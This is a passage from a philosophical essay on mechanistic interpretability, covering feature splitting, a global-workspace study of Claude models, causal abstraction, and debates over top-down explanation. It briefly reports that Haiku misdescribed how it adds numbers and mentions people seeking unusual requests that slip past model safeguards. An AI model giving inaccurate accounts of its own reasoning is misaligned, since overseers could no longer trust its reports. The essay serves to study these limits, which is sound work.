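Addition is also one of the cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues say that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the texts they tried, and that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. We therefore can't assume that the rest of Haiku's behaviour divides into parts as neatly.

The cascade for addition has three levels: the sum, its pathways, and the features in each pathway. It stops at the features because going further would require showing how Haiku's real neurons do the work that a substitute model assigns to the features. A biologist stops at the NMDA receptor for a different reason, knowing that the receptor exists and leaving its chemistry to someone else.

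### Do features contain smaller features?

If features had features inside them, researchers could keep explaining each one by its parts without going down to neurons. When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same network, several narrower features often replace a broad one. This "feature splitting" may at first suggest that features do contain other features. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a feature that makes Haiku output "during", using twelve texts for which that was the next word. Each feature they found was active in only some of the texts, and the features in larger dictionaries tended to be even more specific.

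But these narrower features are not parts of the broad one. A poodle is a kind of dog, and no dog has a poodle among its working parts. In the same way, saying "during" in a history book is one case of saying "during". If B is a broad feature and N₁ and N₂ are the narrower ones that replace it, then roughly

texts that activate B = texts that activate N₁ or N₂.

On a given text, N₁ may do by itself everything that B would have done. But the parts of a mechanism do different things on the same occasion and produce the result together. The features for 6, for 9 and for 6 + 9 work together this way, so they are parts of the ones-digit pathway. Feature splitting gives finer and coarser descriptions of the same activity, which Povich and Craver would call levels of description.

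Ameisen and colleagues often group features with similar roles by hand. In the 18-layer model, for example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts or with different capitalization. When the model is forming an acronym, only the word's first letter matters, so the researchers treat the three features as one unit. This makes the description more useful for that task, but it doesn't reveal a larger mechanism with three cooperating parts.

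It also seems that splitting can distort the categories. A narrow feature may take over some of the cases that belong to a broad one, so that the broad feature represents "US cities except New York and Los Angeles". Ameisen and colleagues call this "feature absorption". The exception probably results more from how the dictionary divides cases among its features than from how the network represents cities.

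Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, have a result that looks more like nesting. They trained a second sparse autoencoder on the patterns of activity that the first had assigned to its features. It often rebuilt one feature's pattern from several others. The pattern for Einstein, for instance, broke down into patterns for a scientist, Germany and a famous person:

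Einstein ≈ a × scientist + b × Germany + c × famous person,

where a, b and c are positive numbers. All three are present whenever the Einstein feature is active, so this isn't just a list of different cases in which it occurs.

The equation still doesn't show that the Einstein feature has a mechanism inside it. The pattern is a sum whose terms can be added in any order, so by Wimsatt's conditions it is an aggregate, like the mass of the circulatory system. "Scientist" is also a broader category than "Einstein", so the equation resembles a definition that narrows down a large class by adding conditions. To show that the three patterns are working parts, researchers would have to change them one at a time. If removing the "scientist" pattern left the network unable to answer what Einstein worked on but still able to answer where he was born, that would be evidence that later parts of the network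 use the patterns separately. The patterns would then be parts of the mechanism that answers questions about Einstein, rather than parts of the Einstein feature.

Leask and colleagues also moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of the added features supplied information that the smaller dictionary lacked, while others could replace features it already had. So a small dictionary may be incomplete, and the features of a large one may still break down into simpler patterns. These findings count against the hope that a certain size of dictionary would reveal a network's basic units. They are less of a problem for mechanists, who expect the right division to depend on the phenomenon being explained, but mechanists still need evidence that a proposed division matches how the network works.

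### Is there a level above circuits?

We can also look up a level, for a larger mechanism that uses circuits like the one for addition. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) make the most ambitious proposal so far in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of several of Anthropic's later Claude models. They compare part of the models' activity to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose in the brain. In that theory, many specialised processes work in parallel without our being aware of them, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace, where many other processes can use it. Gurnee and colleagues claim only to describe how the models use information, and take no position on whether the models have experiences.

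They looked for information that a model could put into words. Let h be the model's running state at a certain layer. They calculated how a small change in h would affect the final state, at the same token or later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h(final)/∂h.

Multiplying a state by J and then applying the model's final step, which turns states into words, gives a list of words that the state tends to make the model say at some point. Averaging separates a general tendency to say a word from the effects of one particular text. Each word has its own pattern of activity, and the "J-space" consists of states that combine a small number of these patterns. Typically, about 25 patterns are active at once, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity.

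The J-space includes steps in reasoning that never appear in the output. When the model was given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", its J-space contained "spider", although the text didn't. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with such a hidden step, the swap produced the expected new answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

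Many processes also seem to use the same pattern. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in texts about France's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the answer for China each time. In a larger test, such exchanges succeeded in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and doubling the strength of the exchanges raised this to 101. They worked best with countries and badly with number words.

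Other processes use the same information without going through the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when it had to continue the passage, so the information that the text was Spanish must also have been present in another form.

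The researchers tested whether any strong representation of "spider" would have the same effects, whether or not it was in the J-space. They found the overall pattern for a hidden step without using J, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside accounted for only about 10–15% of the pattern's variation, but exchanging it changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Exchanging the remainder changed the answer in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also held the relevant J-space patterns fixed. Most of the remainder's effect therefore seems to pass through the J-space.

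Finally, they removed the ten most active J-space patterns at each token, except those for words the model was about to output. The strongest version of this removal reduced accuracy almost to zero on the questions with a hidden step, but accuracy hardly fell on classifying the sentiment of a text or finding an answer in a passage. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less if the model could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

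These experiments give good evidence that the J-space does a particular job, but they don't by themselves show that it is at a higher mechanistic level than a circuit. When the model answers the question about legs, the pattern for "spider" comes between the question and the answer, so it is part of the mechanism that produces the answer. The J-space as a whole is active in a band of layers from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model, which makes it a stage of processing. Similarly, a shared noticeboard in an office is not at a higher level than the people who use it, because both are parts of the office.

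The better candidate for a higher level is the mechanism that includes the J-space and the circuits that write to it and read from it. One experiment shows a little of how it works. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-space showed 21 most strongly, then 42 about eight percentage points further through the model, and finally 49 in the last layers. Each number is the result of one operation and, except for the last, an input to the next. A circuit for adding two numbers could be part of such a mechanism, and the mechanism would then explain when the circuit operates and what happens to its result. But Lindsey and colleagues traced addition in an older model, so we can't simply combine the two findings into one cascade.

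There are other reasons for caution. The method finds only words that correspond to a single token, and many concepts need more than one. It finds almost nothing meaningful in the first third of the layers, which could mean that the workspace begins later or that the method fails there. Exchanges of number words may have failed because the patterns the method finds for numbers are not the ones the model calculates with. The comparison with the brain is also incomplete. The brain's workspace is thought to send information back to the processes that supplied it, whereas in one pass through a transformer information moves only towards later layers.

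Anthropic invited outside comments on the work, according to its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Two of the commentators, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped develop the workspace theory of the brain. They say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that Anthropic's report was still changing as they wrote, partly in response to their questions. So the work has had expert criticism, which is different from another group repeating the experiments.

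### Does training produce nearly separate parts?

Simon expected complex systems to consist of units whose parts interact mostly with each other, because such systems are easier to assemble and more stable. The argument about assembly doesn't carry over well to neural networks. Training changes all the weights together instead of joining finished pieces, and an interrupted run can resume from a saved copy. The usual measure of error also depends only on the output, so it doesn't directly reward keeping parts separate.

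The argument about stability may be stronger. A feature for adding 6 and 9 is useful in sums, tables and references, so a network with a limited number of neurons benefits from learning it once and reusing it. A part that works in many contexts can't depend too closely on the details of any one of them. This gives some reason to expect reusable parts, but they may still interfere with one another, because superposition saves neurons by making features share them.

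The evidence is similarly mixed. Ameisen and colleagues found that the weights connect almost every feature to almost every later one, because all features act through the same running state. Many of the strongest connections link features that are never active together, so these connections have no effect in practice. When the researchers kept only the features that were active in two-digit sums, most of the remaining connections made sense. A network may therefore be much closer to decomposable on one kind of task than its weights as a whole suggest. The separation is imperfect even on a single text, however, since an account typically explained about a fifth less of the behaviour after the researchers discarded nine tenths of its elements.

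The J-space could be a sign of near decomposability on a larger scale. Units that interact weakly might well communicate through a small shared channel, and the J-space is small, with about 25 active patterns. But most of the activity passing between layers lies outside the J-space, and Gurnee and colleagues say they haven't shown that the remaining processing consists of separate modules with specific functions.

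Some researchers look for separate parts in the weights instead of in the activity. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed a way of doing this in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). If θ stands for all the weights of a trained network, they look for components that add up to it:

θ = θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃ + …

Parameter decomposition splits a network's parameters into components, chosen so that each is as simple as possible and the network needs only a few of them for any one input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a version that needs less computation and is more reliable than the earlier method. Both methods recovered the expected mechanisms in small networks designed as tests. These are favourable cases, because the researchers knew in advance that there were separate mechanisms to find, so we can't infer from them how far a large language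 model can be decomposed.

The approach changes what we should look for, because each component can include a little of every weight, and two components may use the same neurons and still do unrelated jobs. Hora's watches were made of physically separate pieces, but a network could be nearly decomposable in what its parts do even if none of them occupies a separate place. Kästner and Crook are probably right that near-decomposability is a matter of degree, to be settled by experiment for each network.

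## When is a higher-level account of a network true of it?

Haiku said that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. That method gives the right answer to every sum, but Haiku's features showed no sign of it. An account of a network can therefore predict its outputs and still be wrong about how the network produces them. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out a stricter test, in which researchers change something inside the network, make the corresponding change in a simple algorithm, and check whether the two still agree.

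### Two routes to the same result

Let N be the detailed network and H the simpler, higher-level algorithm. To compare them we need two translations. The first, τ, turns a state of the network into a state of the algorithm. The second, ω, turns a change to the network into a change to the algorithm. H is a causal abstraction of N if, for every change i that ω covers,

τ(Run(Nᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

On the left, we change the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the change, make it in the algorithm and run the algorithm. Both must give the same result.

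The translation usually discards detail. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives the example of a small network that receives two pairs of binary digits and computes whether the digits are equal in both pairs or in neither. The algorithm checks whether the digits in each pair are equal, then compares the two answers. The network has two neurons for the first pair, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which are both zero only if the digits are equal. It has two more for the second pair, and another layer that combines the results. Translating this network into the algorithm takes three kinds of simplification.

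| Simplification | In this network |
|---|---|
| Ignore some neurons | The layer that combines the results has no counterpart in the algorithm |
| Merge neurons | The two neurons for a pair become one variable |
| Merge values | (0, 0) becomes "equal", while (1, 0) and (0, 1) become "unequal" |

An even simpler case comes from Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. A network adds three numbers, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that it first computes S = a + b, holds the result at some place P, and then adds c. We can test this in four steps:

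1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6, and according to the hypothesis S is 3.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the state at P. According to the hypothesis, S is now 9.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but replace the state at P with the recorded one.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

This is called an interchange intervention. An output of 12 would agree with the hypothesis, but it would be weak evidence because each number in the second input is 3 more than the corresponding number in the first, so replacing any two of them adds 6 to the total. A second input with uneven differences, such as (4, 6, 9), makes a better test.

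| What P contributes to the output | Output with the state from (4, 5, 6) | Output with the state from (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| b + c | 12 | 16 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |

### What a score below 100% means

Researchers summarise many such tests by the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If a, b and c are single digits, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ways to pair them. If the outputs matched for every pair, and also matched in every such test of the place that holds c, the algorithm would be a causal abstraction of the network.

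That would be better evidence than researchers can get from a "probe", a small model trained to read information from a network's activity. A probe might find the value of c at P even if no later neuron used it there. In an interchange intervention, the information has to affect the output.

A lower score is harder to interpret, partly because even a false hypothesis gets some matches. Suppose P contributes nothing, so the output never changes. The prediction will still be right whenever a + b is the same in both inputs, which for single digits is 6.7% of the time. If the network has only two outputs, as in the task with pairs, guessing would be right about half the time. So a score of 60% would be impressive for the sums but poor for the pairs.

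The same score can also result from different kinds of failure. Suppose a network adds a and b first unless a is 9, when it uses another route. The hypothesis is right for 90% of inputs, but each test involves two inputs, and the chance that neither starts with 9 is 0.9 × 0.9, so the score may be only a little above 81%. Another network might get the same score because its state at P is slightly unreliable for every input. The hypothesis is an approximation for this second network, whereas for the first it is correct with a clear exception, which we could find by checking which tests failed. The score also depends on how often each kind of input appears in the tests, so leaving out inputs that start with 9 would raise the first network's score to 100%.

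Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences were full of words like "every", "no" and "not", and the correct answers came from an algorithm that worked through the sentences phrase by phrase. BERT, an early transformer language model, got 88% of a difficult test set right, and an older type of network got 46%. Interchange interventions revealed part of the algorithm's structure in BERT and none of it in the older network. Such partial matches are the usual aim with large models, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024).

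### Why a perfect score may not reveal the parts

Causal abstraction relates two descriptions of the same network, so its levels are levels of description rather than mechanistic levels. The translation between them resembles one of Nagel's bridge laws in that it links the algorithm's S to the activity of neurons. Unlike a bridge law, it must also hold when we interfere with the network. Each translation applies to only one network, so the same algorithm can be true of two networks that work on quite different principles inside.

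Although the translation assigns S to a particular place, it does not necessarily find the network's parts. Suppose a network has three hidden neurons that copy the inputs (h₁ = a, h₂ = b and h₃ = c) and an output neuron that adds all three at once. Let P be the pair h₁ and h₂, and let the translation define S as h₁ + h₂. If we replace the values (1, 2) in P with (4, 5) when c = 3, the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as the hypothesis predicts. The prediction is also right for every other pair of inputs, so the hypothesis that the network first computes a + b scores 100%.

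This network never adds a to b before it adds c, yet the hypothesis that it does scores 100%, because the output depends on h₁ and h₂ only through their sum. For the same reason, the hypothesis that the network starts with b + c also scores 100% when that sum is located in h₂ and h₃. Both algorithms correctly describe which differences in the neurons matter to the output but get the order of the steps wrong. The bridge law for gases is similar, because it refers to an average energy, which is not one of the things in the tin.

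Geiger and colleagues interpret a perfect match as showing that the network combines a and b at P. To justify that conclusion, we have to show, as mechanistic explanations normally do, how P's state comes about, how later neurons use it, and that these operations would together produce the sum. In this network, looking inside P would immediately reveal two separate copies. In the network that compares pairs, the explanation has to restore the layer that the algorithm leaves out, because the comparison begins there. If the network does more than add, we also need to know when it uses this circuit and what happens to the result.

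Interchange interventions have an advantage over the experiments on Haiku that pushed features below zero. They insert a state that the network produces for some input, so they come closer to meeting Craver and colleagues' matching condition. But the network may never normally combine that state with the activity around it. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues have warned that such combinations can activate "dormant" pathways, which play no part in the network's ordinary behaviour.

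### Eighty-five circuits for one task

Trained networks have the same problem as the copying network, which was chosen to make it obvious. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in many ways. For instance, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for "only the first" and "only the second". The trained network was small enough to search exhaustively.

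Researchers searched a small network for circuits that still computed XOR correctly after the rest of the network was removed, and found 85. They then labelled each neuron in a circuit with a logical operation that fitted its activity. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent sets of labels, which gives about 45,500 explanations of the same network.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and using interchange interventions to look for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms fitted the network perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

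Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that started with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between neurons and an algorithm, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction was no longer statistically significant beyond four tasks. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

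Some of these explanations don't compete. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but a network might contain two copies of it. Removing everything outside a circuit also shows that the circuit could do the task alone, though not what it contributes when the rest of the network is present. XOR is unusually easy to explain in several ways, because it has only four possible inputs and so different labels can fit each neuron's activity. But duplicate copies can't explain why one circuit has hundreds of sets of labels. And since the number of explanations grew with the size of the network, we can't assume that the problem will disappear in large models.

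### When the translation does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a more general result. If researchers may use any translation they like, however complicated, then almost any algorithm is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the same task. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
- different inputs always produce different states in every layer;
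- every layer has some state that leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps;
- the network performs the task correctly.

The second and third assumptions matter most. If every state is unique to one input, a complicated enough translation can identify the input from the state and compute the value the algorithm would have given S. After an interchange, the translation can select a network state that leads to the output the algorithm would give. The network then appears to follow the algorithm, although the translation has carried out the intermediate steps.

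Experiments suggest that this can happen in practice. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The algorithm they tested uses the order in which the names appear to pick the answer. With a flexible, non-linear translation, it matched models of every size, including the two smallest, which never learned the task. It even matched models with random weights perfectly. A model that can't complete the sentence isn't following an algorithm for completing it, so the match must reflect what the translation had learned.

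In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues used a version of the task with pairs to test an algorithm that copies the first item and then computes the answer directly. None of their translations scored much above 50% for this algorithm. They attribute this to the limited capacity of the translations they trained, since the theorem guarantees only that a perfect translation exists, and finding it may be difficult.

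Geiger and colleagues recount that early theories counted a physical system as carrying out a computation if some mapping matched the system's states to the computation's. "Triviality arguments" persuaded many philosophers that this test was too weak, because almost any system could pass it if the mapping could be chosen freely. David Chalmers replied that the system must also divide into parts whose causal relations match those in the computation. Causal abstraction makes that requirement precise, but Sutter and colleagues show that the requirement is still too weak if the mapping can redefine the parts.

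### Which translations should count?

The obvious remedy is to allow only simple translations. Most researchers use linear ones, in which each variable of the algorithm corresponds to certain directions in the network's activity. This makes good mechanistic sense because a neuron's weighted sum lets it respond directly to a quantity that lies along one direction. If a quantity is encoded in a more complicated way, the network needs further steps to extract it, and we should expect to find those steps in the network rather than in our translation.

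Sutter and colleagues' results give linear translations some support. In the largest Pythia model, the score for a linear translation rose as the model learned the task and approached 100% only at the end. The most flexible translation scored almost perfectly throughout training. Fitting the same kind of translation to an untrained network is therefore a useful control, because a high score there can't reflect anything the network has learned.

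But the linear scores were sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so even these translations may have learned part of the task. Evidence also suggests that networks represent some information non-linearly, which a linear translation would miss. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because strict limits on the translation may hide real mechanisms, while loose ones may make the network appear to have mechanisms it lacks.

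Testing a translation on new material eases the dilemma, and Nagel held bridge laws to much the same standard. When Sutter and colleagues trained a translation on one set of names and tested it on another, it scored low. But their translations did work on new sentences with familiar names, so the test material has to differ enough from the training examples.

Without restrictions on translations, almost any algorithm can fit a network. Restrictions can prevent this, but more than one algorithm may still fit. Méloux and colleagues matched variables directly to groups of neurons, without combining their activity into new directions, and still found 159 perfect matches. Two different algorithms also fit the copying network with translations no more complicated than addition.

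### Choosing the better explanation

If several accounts pass the causal test, we could compare them in the way scientists compare theories. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, mention a case in which two research groups had published inconsistent mechanisms for the same model, both of which seemed valid. They propose judging such explanations by their "virtues", which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Three of these matter most when choosing between explanations:

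- An explanation is simple if it needs few entities or a short description.
- It is fruitful if it predicts data that nobody had when they devised it.
- It is hard to vary if small changes would make it worse.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi express the last of these with the quantity

log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability that explanation E gives to the observed data, and k(E) is its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase this quantity.

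We can use the same trade-off to compare translations if we count the translation as part of the explanation. Suppose we run 1,000 tests, each with two possible outputs. A simple translation gives each of its predictions a probability of 90%, and 900 of them are right. With logarithms to base 2, log Acc is 900 × log 0.9 + 100 × log 0.1, or about −469 bits. A complicated translation that correctly predicts every result with certainty scores 0, so it is better only if describing it takes fewer than about 469 extra bits. That is very little for a translation with thousands of adjustable weights.

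This rules out many contrived translations, but the result depends on the number of tests. With 100,000 tests and the same success rates, the complicated translation could use up to 46,900 extra bits. Given enough tests, it might win even on a network with random weights, because it would predict what happens after each interchange. The formula measures how well the network and the translation predict together, not how much each contributes.

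Simplicity has other problems as a way to choose between explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that different measures of simplicity can rank explanations differently. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the circuit with the fewest components still left more than one candidate, and they question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

Fruitfulness is more useful here. For example, Haiku's feature for 6 + 9 also mattered when the model predicted the year in a journal reference. If a translation fitted only to sums also worked on journal references, its success there would be evidence about the network, because the fitting included no journal references.

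### Does there have to be one right account?

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network has "One True Decomposition". They argue that no level of mechanism is uniquely correct, and that the best way to divide a network depends on whether we want to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception. On this view, broad and narrow features may be useful for different purposes, so feature splitting is not necessarily a failure to find the real features.

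Multiple explanations of one system fit the mechanistic account well when they differ in level or purpose. For example, Golgi listed different parts of a nerve cell than Hodgkin and Huxley did. But Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations of the same behaviour, at the same level of simplification and by the same criteria, so a difference in purpose can't reconcile those explanations.

One could respond that an explanation only has to be useful. According to Méloux and colleagues, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues took this position in reply to the worry about dormant pathways, arguing that their method still let researchers predict and control a model's behaviour. Physicists also use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms and make the same predictions.

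For some purposes, a higher-level account only needs to be useful. To make the copying network output 12 when given (1, 2, 3), we could use either hypothesis to choose which pair of neurons to change. But we can't use the hypothesis about a + b to predict what would happen if h₂ stopped working, because it represents h₁ and h₂ as a single unit with the value S and has no variable for either neuron alone. We have to look inside the unit to see that the network would lose b and output a + c. We can therefore accept both algorithms as descriptions of what affects the output, as long as we don't also accept both as accounts of the steps that produce it.

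## Should large models be explained from the top down instead of from their parts?

Anyone with a copy of a trained network can read all its weights, calculate its output for any input and set any number inside it to an exact value. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to being a physicist who could see every particle in the universe and move each atom at will. Yet researchers with this access can't say how a large model does most of what it does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call neural networks "an exemplar of the pitfalls of reductionism".

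Networks are therefore a cleaner test of reduction than cells or brains. When Bechtel objects that the lower-level sciences lack the premises to derive what happens in a cell, a reductionist can answer that a future physics will supply them. With a network, we already have the premises. The weights and the rules of arithmetic take the place of the lower-level laws, the input supplies the boundary conditions, and running the network is the derivation. We still lack what Nagel called connectability, because the derivation contains only numbers, and none of its terms means "carries the 1" or "recognises a harmful request". To connect the numbers to descriptions like these, we need something like a bridge law, which the weights don't include.

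This counts against the strong claim about explanation, that a complete account of the lowest level leaves nothing more to explain. It doesn't count against the claim about what exists, because everything the network computes still follows from its weights and inputs. A reductionist can also reply that the weights contain the whole explanation and that people are too slow to read it. A much faster reader could find out which weights matter to a behaviour by trying every possible change. But that reader would then have derived a higher-level account of the network from the weights, and would still need it alongside them.

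Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the search for mechanisms inside trained networks, have mostly worked up from neurons, features and circuits. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that this is the wrong direction and that researchers should start with a model's large-scale properties.

### Weather, minds and molecules

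Hendrycks and Hiscott's main argument is that complex systems resist reduction to simple mechanisms. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule of air, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour by adding up the contribution of each neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect AI models to resist reduction too, because they also have huge numbers of components with many weak, nonlinear connections.

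Williams and colleagues answer the charge of reductionism by arguing that a mechanistic approach doesn't have to treat lower-level mechanisms as more important or more real than higher ones. Oppenheim and Putnam's programme started from the smallest particles, but meteorologists can reject it and still explain the weather by mechanisms. In a sea breeze, the land warms faster than the water, the air above the land rises, and cooler air moves in from the sea. The parts of this mechanism are large bodies of air. Similarly, the account of how Haiku adds two numbers refers to pathways and features, not individual weights.

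The argument is stronger as a doubt about Herbert Simon's near-decomposability. If every component of a model interacts with most of the others, there may be no useful parts between the neurons and the whole. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that models often keep the same overall behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. They conclude that studying components in isolation reveals much less than studying how they are organised, which mechanists would accept. But the finding also resembles the case of the spare kidney, where removing a working part has no visible effect. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, lists this kind of "self-repair" among the reasons why experiments on networks are hard to interpret. Self-repair makes the parts harder to find, but it doesn't show that there are none.

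Hendrycks and Hiscott also compare models to people who can't explain their own decisions, such as a driver who picks one parking space over the next. This comparison is weaker because a neuroscientist wouldn't have to rely on the driver's report. Researchers didn't rely on Haiku's report either, and they found that it was wrong.

Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that nobody has proved that models reason by processes people can grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also treat this as a conjecture. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds that people can understand the algorithms that let networks generalise to new cases. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed if the principle is false, and they accept that a network may sometimes have memorised its answers or rely on faulty rules of thumb.

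### A terabyte and a paragraph

Size is another problem, because the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a paragraph short enough to keep in mind takes up less than a kilobyte. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could compress a model's behaviour that far. They add that success would suggest the model itself could be much smaller. They quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to detect a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved "ages ago".

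Hinton's remark is about rules that could replace a network, and an explanation doesn't have to replace the network. We can describe Haiku's pathways for addition in a paragraph, but that paragraph wouldn't be enough to run Haiku, and it would explain only one of the things Haiku does.

A nested explanation of the whole model could be very long and still be usable. Suppose that each paragraph takes up a kilobyte and refers to ten others, which explain the parts it mentions. Ten levels of such paragraphs would contain

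1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ ≈ 1.1 billion paragraphs,

or about 1.1 terabytes of text. But someone with a particular question could follow one path from top to bottom and read only ten of them.

This works only if the model is nearly decomposable. If the paragraphs on one path make sense only alongside those on many other paths, the reader has to read those too. Nesting can make a long explanation readable, but somebody still has to do the work of discovering what to write. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives an idea of the scale in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, the April 2025 essay to which Hendrycks and Hiscott were responding. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts.

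### The cases a summary leaves out

Any explanation that leaves out detail is likely to leave out exceptions. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that much of a model's complexity exists to deal with cases that no simple rule covers, and that risks often arise in these cases.

If a model answers ten million requests a day, an account that correctly predicts what it will do with 99.9% of them will be wrong about 10,000 a day. We can't assume these errors are harmless, because people who want to misuse a model look for unusual requests that get past its safeguards. The disguised request for password-stealing software was unusual in this way, and researchers couldn't work out why Haiku refused it.

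Knowing a mechanism helps to predict some exceptions. If Haiku got the last digit of a sum right but its rough estimate was off by more than 5 and less than 15, we would expect the answer to be wrong by exactly 10. For example, 36 + 59 would come out as 85 or 105. We couldn't predict this from a record of Haiku's correct answers. Williams and colleagues recommend studying such patterns of error, since different algorithms fail in different ways.

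But this only covers exceptions that come from a mechanism researchers have already found. If an undiscovered mechanism takes over in rare circumstances, nesting doesn't help researchers anticipate it. The objection about edge cases therefore still applies to nested explanations, and it also applies to top-down accounts, which leave out even more detail.

### How bad is the record?

Hendrycks and Hiscott say that the returns from interpretability research have been "roughly nonexistent". They support this with five examples.

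| Method | Aim | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Show what makes a neuron respond | Neurons often respond to unrelated things, and many of the images are hard to interpret |
| Saliency maps | Highlight the parts of an input that affect the output | The maps barely changed when researchers gave some layers random values |
| Texts that most activate a neuron in BERT | Show what the neuron represents | The pattern disappeared when researchers used a different set of texts |
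| Circuit analysis of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights | Find the components that perform a task | It took months, and the components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly |
| Sparse autoencoders | Find features that people can understand | They did worse than a simple method at detecting harmful requests |

Saliency maps pick out parts of the input and don't describe a mechanism inside the network, so they don't belong with the other cases. The failures with BERT and Chinchilla are more serious. Researchers thought they had found what a part of each model did, but a modest change in the inputs showed that they had at best found some of what it did.

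Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published the autoencoder result in March 2025. They wanted to know whether features would help with a practical task, telling harmful requests from harmless ones. They compared features with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of a model's activity, using weights learned from labelled examples. They expected a detector using only a few features to cope better with unfamiliar kinds of request, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples.

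The opposite happened. On unfamiliar requests, the linear probe scored 0.999, so it almost always ranked a harmful request above a harmless one. The best single feature couldn't even fit the training examples. About twenty features together could, but did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. A probe trained on the autoencoder's copy of the activity scored 0.039 to 0.048 lower on these requests, so the copy had lost some of the relevant information. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found that simple methods could match autoencoders on several tasks of this kind.

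These results show that the features made poor detectors, but not necessarily that they aren't working parts, since a probe can read information that the network doesn't use. Smith and colleagues also suggest that the model may have no simple concept of harmful intent for an autoencoder to find. The results would reflect a failure of the autoencoder only if the model has such a concept and the autoencoder missed or blurred it.

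The Google DeepMind team stopped prioritizing autoencoders, and by December 2025 reverse-engineering whole models was no longer its main goal. It now recommends choosing a practical problem, trying the simplest methods first and measuring whether they work. Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with the team's leader, Neel Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

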